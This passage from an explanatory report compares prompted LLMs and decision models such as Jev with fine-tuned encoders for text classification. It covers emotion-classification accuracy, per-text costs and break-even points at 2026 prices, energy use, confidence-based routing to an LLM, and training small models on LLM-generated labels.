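Piccolo and colleagues compared models that were not fine-tuned for the task with encoders trained on all the available data, rather than measuring how performance changed with the amount of data. They collected ten datasets of social media texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and kept only texts labelled with exactly one of four emotions (joy, sadness, anger or fear). They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on each dataset. Both had already been trained to classify emotions, tabularisai's model on synthetic texts and XLM-EMO on real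 ones. Training is in-domain when the training and test texts come from the same dataset, and out-of-domain when they come from different datasets for the same task.

Jev (70.8), OpenAI's decision service (70.7) and GPT-6 Luna (70.6) had the highest average macro-F1 of the untrained systems. The tabularisai encoder trained in-domain averaged 71.7. The table lists Jev's and the encoder's scores, sorted by training set size.

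| Dataset | Training texts | Jev | Encoder, in-domain | Encoder, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiEmotions-It (Italian comments) | 1,305 | 63.9 | 57.5 | 47.8 |
| BRIGHTER (German Reddit posts) | 1,388 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| EMit (Italian tweets) | 1,432 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 61.1 |
| EmoEvent (English tweets) | 1,995 | 78.3 | 76.4 | 62.3 |
| SemEval-2018 (Spanish tweets) | 2,368 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 61.0 |
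| EmoEvent (Spanish tweets) | 2,569 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 67.8 |
| Universal Joy (German Facebook posts) | 3,532 | 48.6 | 51.2 | 40.8 |
| Universal Joy (French Facebook posts) | 3,800 | 50.2 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| SemEval-2018 (English tweets) | 4,257 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 63.2 |
| GoEmotions (English Reddit comments) | 24,802 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 51.7 |
| Average | | 70.8 | 71.7 | 55.3 |

The untrained systems and the in-domain encoder differ by about one point, but this doesn't show that they perform equally well. The 90% interval for Jev's difference from the encoder runs from −4.0 to 0.7 points. Against XLM-EMO, on the eight datasets XLM-EMO had not been trained on, the interval extends down to −4.9. The data therefore can't exclude a deficit of 4 to 5 points. Showing equivalence within two points would have required test sets at least four times as large.

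The results also varied widely between datasets. The three untrained systems beat the in-domain encoders by 13 to 16 points on BRIGHTER and lost to them by 17 to 22 on GoEmotions. Without GoEmotions, Jev would lead the tabularisai encoder by one point on average instead of trailing by one. For a dataset outside the study, Piccolo and colleagues estimate that Jev could do anywhere from 22 points worse to 20 points better, so the average difference of −0.9 is a poor guide to any particular project.

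Jev generally did better where the encoder had fewer training texts. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between training size and Jev's advantage over the encoder is negative for all three leading systems. But the datasets differ in much more than size, so the table only loosely resembles a learning curve. For example, the encoder scored higher on EMit, which has about as many training texts as BRIGHTER.

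GoEmotions, on which ChatGPT did so badly in 2023 with all 28 labels, has unusual labelling conventions as well as the most training data. The four-emotion version merges many positive labels into "joy". Jev labelled 23% of the joy comments as anger or sadness, compared with 8% for the in-domain encoder. Either the conventions or the 24,802 training texts could explain the encoder's lead, and we would need a learning curve on GoEmotions itself to tell which.

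The two Universal Joy datasets are poor evidence for either side. One test set has a single text labelled as fear and the other has two, so a quarter of each macro-F1 score depends on one or two answers.

### When the labels come from another dataset

Many users have labelled data only from a different source, and training on such out-of-domain data helped much less. Moving to a different dataset lowered the tabularisai encoder's score by 16.3 points on average and XLM-EMO's by 9.5. The three leading untrained systems scored about 15 points higher than the tabularisai encoder trained out-of-domain and more than 8 points higher than XLM-EMO. The lead over tabularisai should extend to new datasets, but the lead over XLM-EMO may not, because it varied so much between datasets.

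These averages include every other dataset as a source, even unsuitable ones, whereas a careful user would pick a similar one. Piccolo and colleagues checked the most favourable case by choosing the best source for each test set after seeing the results. Jev still led tabularisai by 7.1 points and XLM-EMO by 4.8, though with so few datasets the lead might not hold elsewhere. The best source was often the same collection in another language, such as the Spanish EmoEvent tweets for the English ones, so shared annotation rules seem to have mattered more than shared language.

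Further training on labels from a different dataset can lower a model's score. XLM-EMO averaged 61.6 as downloaded and 59.6 after further training on another emotion dataset, perhaps because the new labels overwrote some of what it had learned from a broader collection. The same kind of training raised the tabularisai encoder, which was originally trained on artificial texts, from 52.5 to 55.3. For a user whose only labels come from other datasets, the downloaded XLM-EMO was the best encoder in this study, but it still scored about 6 points below the leading zero-shot systems.

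## What does each approach cost to run, and can they be combined?

Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes at the start, when people label examples and a GPU trains the model. After that, each text costs very little. Prompting costs almost nothing to start, but the user pays for every text. Let F be the fixed cost of the fine-tuned model, c_s its cost per text, and c_L the LLM's cost per text. The fine-tuned model becomes cheaper overall once the number of texts N passes

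N = F / (c_L − c_s)

If the LLM costs no more per text than the small model, the fine-tuned model never pays back its fixed cost.

An LLM provider charges by the token:

c_L = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

With a large language model, the user pays for the instruction, the label list and any worked examples again with each text, because they are part of the input. For a small model on a rented server, the cost per text is the processing time in seconds multiplied by the server's price per second.

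### Encoders against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) applied these two formulas to three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and two prompted LLMs. The encoders ran on a rented Google server with two virtual processors and no GPU. The table shows each model's macro-F1 and its cost per million texts at January 2026 prices. The LLM results are for prompts with no worked examples.

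| Dataset | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 2 labels | 93.4, $25 | 96.1, $843 | 96.5, $1,175 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences, 2 labels | 94.4, $8 | 87.0, $192 | 91.8, $327 |
| AG News topics, 4 labels | 94.4, $10 | 87.9, $276 | 91.4, $441 |
| DBPedia encyclopedia entries, 14 labels | 99.4, $11 | 96.1, $463 | 98.8, $752 |

The LLMs cost 25 to 70 times as much as BERT. The study's abstract reports that the encoders were also 10 to 100 times faster, but its measurements show a smaller gap. Median response times were 0.1 to 0.6 seconds for the encoders, 0.3 to 0.4 for GPT-4o and 1.0 to 1.4 for Claude. The largest gap was 14-fold, between DistilBERT and Claude on SST-2. On the long IMDB reviews, GPT-4o was faster than BERT and RoBERTa.

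Valdes Gonzalez ranked the models by F1 divided by cost, with a penalty for slow answers, and DistilBERT came first on every dataset. This score gives accuracy little weight, because a model with half the F1 and a third of the cost would rank higher. The study also used Pareto analysis, which discards a model only if another is at least as good on accuracy, cost and latency and better on at least one of them. By this test, the encoders beat both LLMs on three datasets, but not on IMDB, where the LLMs were more accurate. There, GPT-4o labeled about 12,700 more reviews per million correctly than RoBERTa for an extra $810, or about six cents per additional correct label, which some users would pay.

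The cost figures exclude training and labels. One pass through the training data took at most 53 minutes on a single GPU, so training would add little to the cost. The labels came free with the public datasets, which have between 25,000 and 560,000 training texts, but someone starting a new task would have to pay for labels.

### The break-even point at late-2026 prices

*Best of Both Worlds*, a paper from Walmart (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026), puts the cost of human labelling for a 16-topic survey task at about $11,000. If that covers all 30,000 labelled responses, each label cost about 37 cents, and 1,000 labels would cost about $370.

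The next table uses that $370 as the fixed cost. It assumes AG News texts, with 106 input tokens and one output token each, and a BERT that costs $10.44 per million texts. The GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, and the GPT-4o prices come from a September version of OpenAI's *Pricing*. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the GPT-5.6 prices before and after a cut on 30 July.

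| LLM | Price per million input and output tokens | Cost of a million texts | Texts needed for BERT to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $1,114 | 0.3 million |
| GPT-4o | $2.50, $10 | $276 | 1.4 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2, $10 | $223 | 1.7 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | $1, $6 | $112 | 3.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20, $1.20 | $22 | 31 million |
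| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $11 | 530 million |

The cheapest LLM now costs about the same per text as BERT did on a rented server in January. The last break-even figure is unstable because it comes from dividing by a difference of 70 cents, but even if BERT ran for free, it would take 33 million texts to recover the $370. OpenAI also halves its prices for batch jobs, which would make GPT-6 Luna cheaper than BERT. OpenAI's announcement of the July price cut, *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, lists classifying customer interactions among the uses that lower prices could make economical. The finding that encoders are 10 to 100 times cheaper therefore still holds against the more expensive LLMs, but not against the cheapest ones on short texts.

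This comparison assumes that GPT-6 Luna is accurate enough for the task, which we can't tell from the study of GPT-4o and Claude. It also assumes that the model answers in one token. If it wrote 200 tokens of reasoning first, the cost of processing a million texts would rise from $11 to $111.

Longer prompts affect cost just as much. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026), GPT-6 Luna cost $290 per million requests, 26 times its estimated cost on AG News. The decision model Jev cost $90 per million with nearly the same accuracy (75.5% against 75.6%). In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), Jev scored 1.6 points below OpenAI's larger Sol model on hate-speech tests, at 3% of the cost and a quarter of the latency.

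A fine-tuned model is harder to justify against a service this cheap. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Li (2026) fine-tuned Laya, an open decision model built on an encoder, for several kinds of task. Where it matched Jev to within a set margin, it needed between 250 and 8,000 labels, which cost $93 to $2,960 at 37 cents each. At the contact centre's price for Jev, Laya would have to handle between 1 and 33 million requests to recover the cost of the labels, even if it cost nothing to run.

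Users can also cut the cost of prompting by putting several texts in one prompt, so that they pay for the instruction and examples once per prompt instead of once per text. In the Walmart study, putting 20 survey responses in each prompt cut GPT-3.5's bill for 10,000 responses from $16 to $4.80 with no loss of F1, though about 4% of the responses got no answer. With 50 per prompt, that share rose to 41.5%.

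### Energy

List prices include discounts and profit margins, so they are a poor measure of the computing an LLM needs. Zschache and Hartwig (2025) measured electricity use directly in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*. Their main dataset contains 378 public comments on where Germany should store its nuclear waste, sorted into 14 topics. They trained simple classifiers on half of the comments, tested them and 11 zero-shot LLMs on the other 189, and repeated this with ten different splits.

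| Model | Accuracy | Energy for 189 texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on character sequences | 41% | Under 0.01 Wh | 0.01 s |
| Logistic regression on an encoder's vectors | 57% | 0.12 Wh | 1.6 s |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 45% | 5.6 Wh | 36 s |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 51% | 48.7 Wh | 164 s |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 48% | 48.6 Wh | 162 s |
| Llama 70B trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 702 Wh | 42 min |

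The most accurate model used about 1/400 of the energy of the best LLM. It kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only a classifier on top, rather than fine-tuning the encoder. A fine-tuned encoder of the same size would do nearly the same computation per text, so its energy use should be similar. Reasoning multiplied the 70-billion-parameter Llama's energy use by 14 without making it more accurate.

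The accuracy result did not carry over to four public datasets. With 200 training texts each, the simple classifiers scored below at least one LLM on every dataset, by 25 points on five-star Yelp ratings and by 2 on emotions. On AG News, Llama 70B got 88% right and the best simple classifier 83%, but Llama used 34 Wh per 200 texts and the classifier used 0.002 Wh. Zschache and Hartwig note that the LLMs may have seen these datasets in training. The small Qwen's score of 1% on a four-way choice of news topic looks like an output-format failure.

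The exact ratios are uncertain. The measuring software sampled power every 15 seconds, which is too infrequent to measure a two-second program accurately. The large models took nearly a second per text, which suggests that they processed texts one at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which uses less energy per request. Neither problem is likely to account for all of a 400-fold difference.

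Energy use is also a reason not to fine-tune an LLM when an encoder would work well enough. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, a tuned LLM needed far fewer labels than an encoder when there were many classes. But on the nuclear waste comments, an LLM with 8 billion parameters used about 50 times as much energy per text as the encoder-based classifier, and fine-tuning doesn't make the LLM smaller. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, who would have to tune an open model or find another provider.

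### Routing hard texts to the LLM

A small model and an LLM can share the work. In routing, also called a cascade, the small model labels every text and reports its confidence, usually the probability of its top label. The program keeps the label if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the text to the LLM. If r is the share of texts sent on, the cost per text is

c_s + r × c_L

Running a small model on every text and passing only some to the LLM is cheaper than using the LLM for everything when the fraction passed on, r, is below 1 − c_s / c_L, where c_s and c_L are the small model's and the LLM's costs per text. On AG News, a BERT that passes texts to GPT-6.1 Sol saves money as long as it passes on fewer than 95% of them. With GPT-6 Luna, it would have to pass on fewer than 6%, so routing to a very cheap LLM saves almost nothing. Accuracy improves only if the LLM is better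 than the small model on the texts it receives.

Mathur and colleagues tested routing on their survey responses. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based model on 21,000 labelled responses and sent a response to GPT-3.5 when the fine-tuned model's confidence was below 0.5.

| System | F1 | Inference cost, relative to GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone, best prompts | 83% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-based model alone | 96% | Not given |
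| Routing | 97.5% | 4.4% |

GPT-3.5, with an F1 of 83%, can improve on RoBERTa's 96% if it is more accurate than RoBERTa on the texts it receives. If GPT-3.5's bill was proportional to the number of texts, it received about 440 of the 10,000 responses. If we treat F1 as accuracy, a gain of 1.5 points means 150 more correct answers, so GPT-3.5 must have been about 34 points more accurate than RoBERTa on those 440. This is plausible because RoBERTa should be wrong more than half the time when it gives its best guess a probability below 0.5.

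The 4.4% covers inference only. Running GPT-3.5 on all 10,000 responses cost $16, while the labels for RoBERTa cost about $11,000, so the company would have to classify about seven million responses before routing saved money overall. GPT-3.5 is also old, and its input price in OpenAI's September list was five times that of GPT-6 Luna in November. A newer LLM would probably score higher than 83% alone, which would weaken the case for labelling 30,000 responses. Some of GPT-3.5's errors would remain, however. For example, the annotators counted the one-word response "snack" as a comment about benefits, which no general model could be expected to know.

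Newer cascades start with a decision model, which needs no labels for the task. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes two that use the decision model Jev. In the first, tested on 18 social-science tasks, Jev's low-confidence answers went to an LLM, and the cascade matched or beat the LLM alone at a fraction of its cost. In the second, Jev judged the quality of answers and passed doubtful cases to a stronger judge. This kept nearly all of the stronger judge's accuracy for a little over half its cost.

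Routing depends on a good threshold, and the obvious way to choose one is unreliable. Suppose a company wants 95% of the answers it accepts automatically to be right. It tries several thresholds on a labelled sample and picks the lowest that reaches 95%. If 95 of 100 accepted answers in the sample were right, the true rate could easily be 90%, and trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely. Brom and Li found that thresholds chosen this way missed their accuracy target in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter method, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical lower bound on its accuracy meets the target, succeeded in all 190.

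The stricter method can still fail when the incoming texts differ from the sample. Brom and Li set a threshold for Jev on English requests and applied it to 51 other language versions of the same data. The 95% guarantee held in only 8 of them. Ordinary typing errors also broke guarantees that had held on clean text. A company that routes texts therefore needs to label new samples periodically, a cost that the break-even formula leaves out.

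### Training the small model on an LLM's labels

An LLM can also write the training labels, which removes most of the fixed cost. At November prices, GPT-6 Astra would label 10,000 texts of AG News length for about $11, compared with $3,700 for people at 37 cents each. Suppose a user has a million such texts to label:

- Astra labels all of them: $1,114
- Astra labels 10,000, and BERT learns from those and labels the other 990,000: $11.14 + $10.34, or about $21

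The user needed labels for the first 10,000 texts anyway, so the only extra costs are the training run and the work of setting it up. The saving is about 98%.

It is harder to say how accurate this arrangement is. Valdes Gonzalez recommends it, and Mathur and colleagues suggest mixing LLM and human labels, but neither study tested its suggestion. The South Slavic study by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues offers some evidence that the arrangement can be accurate. Its topic encoders were trained only on LLM-written labels and beat most of the prompted LLMs.

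A small model trained this way learns how the LLM interprets the labels, including its consistent mistakes. Random errors in the LLM's labels do less harm because they don't form a pattern the small model can learn. The method suits topics and ordinary sentiment, where LLMs already do well, much better than tasks like the misinformation replies, where the annotators' meaning of "belief" differed from the usual one. An encoder trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's generic labels for those comments would have learned to miss most of the belief class. A few hundred human labels, at 37 cents each, would reveal such a mismatch before any training.
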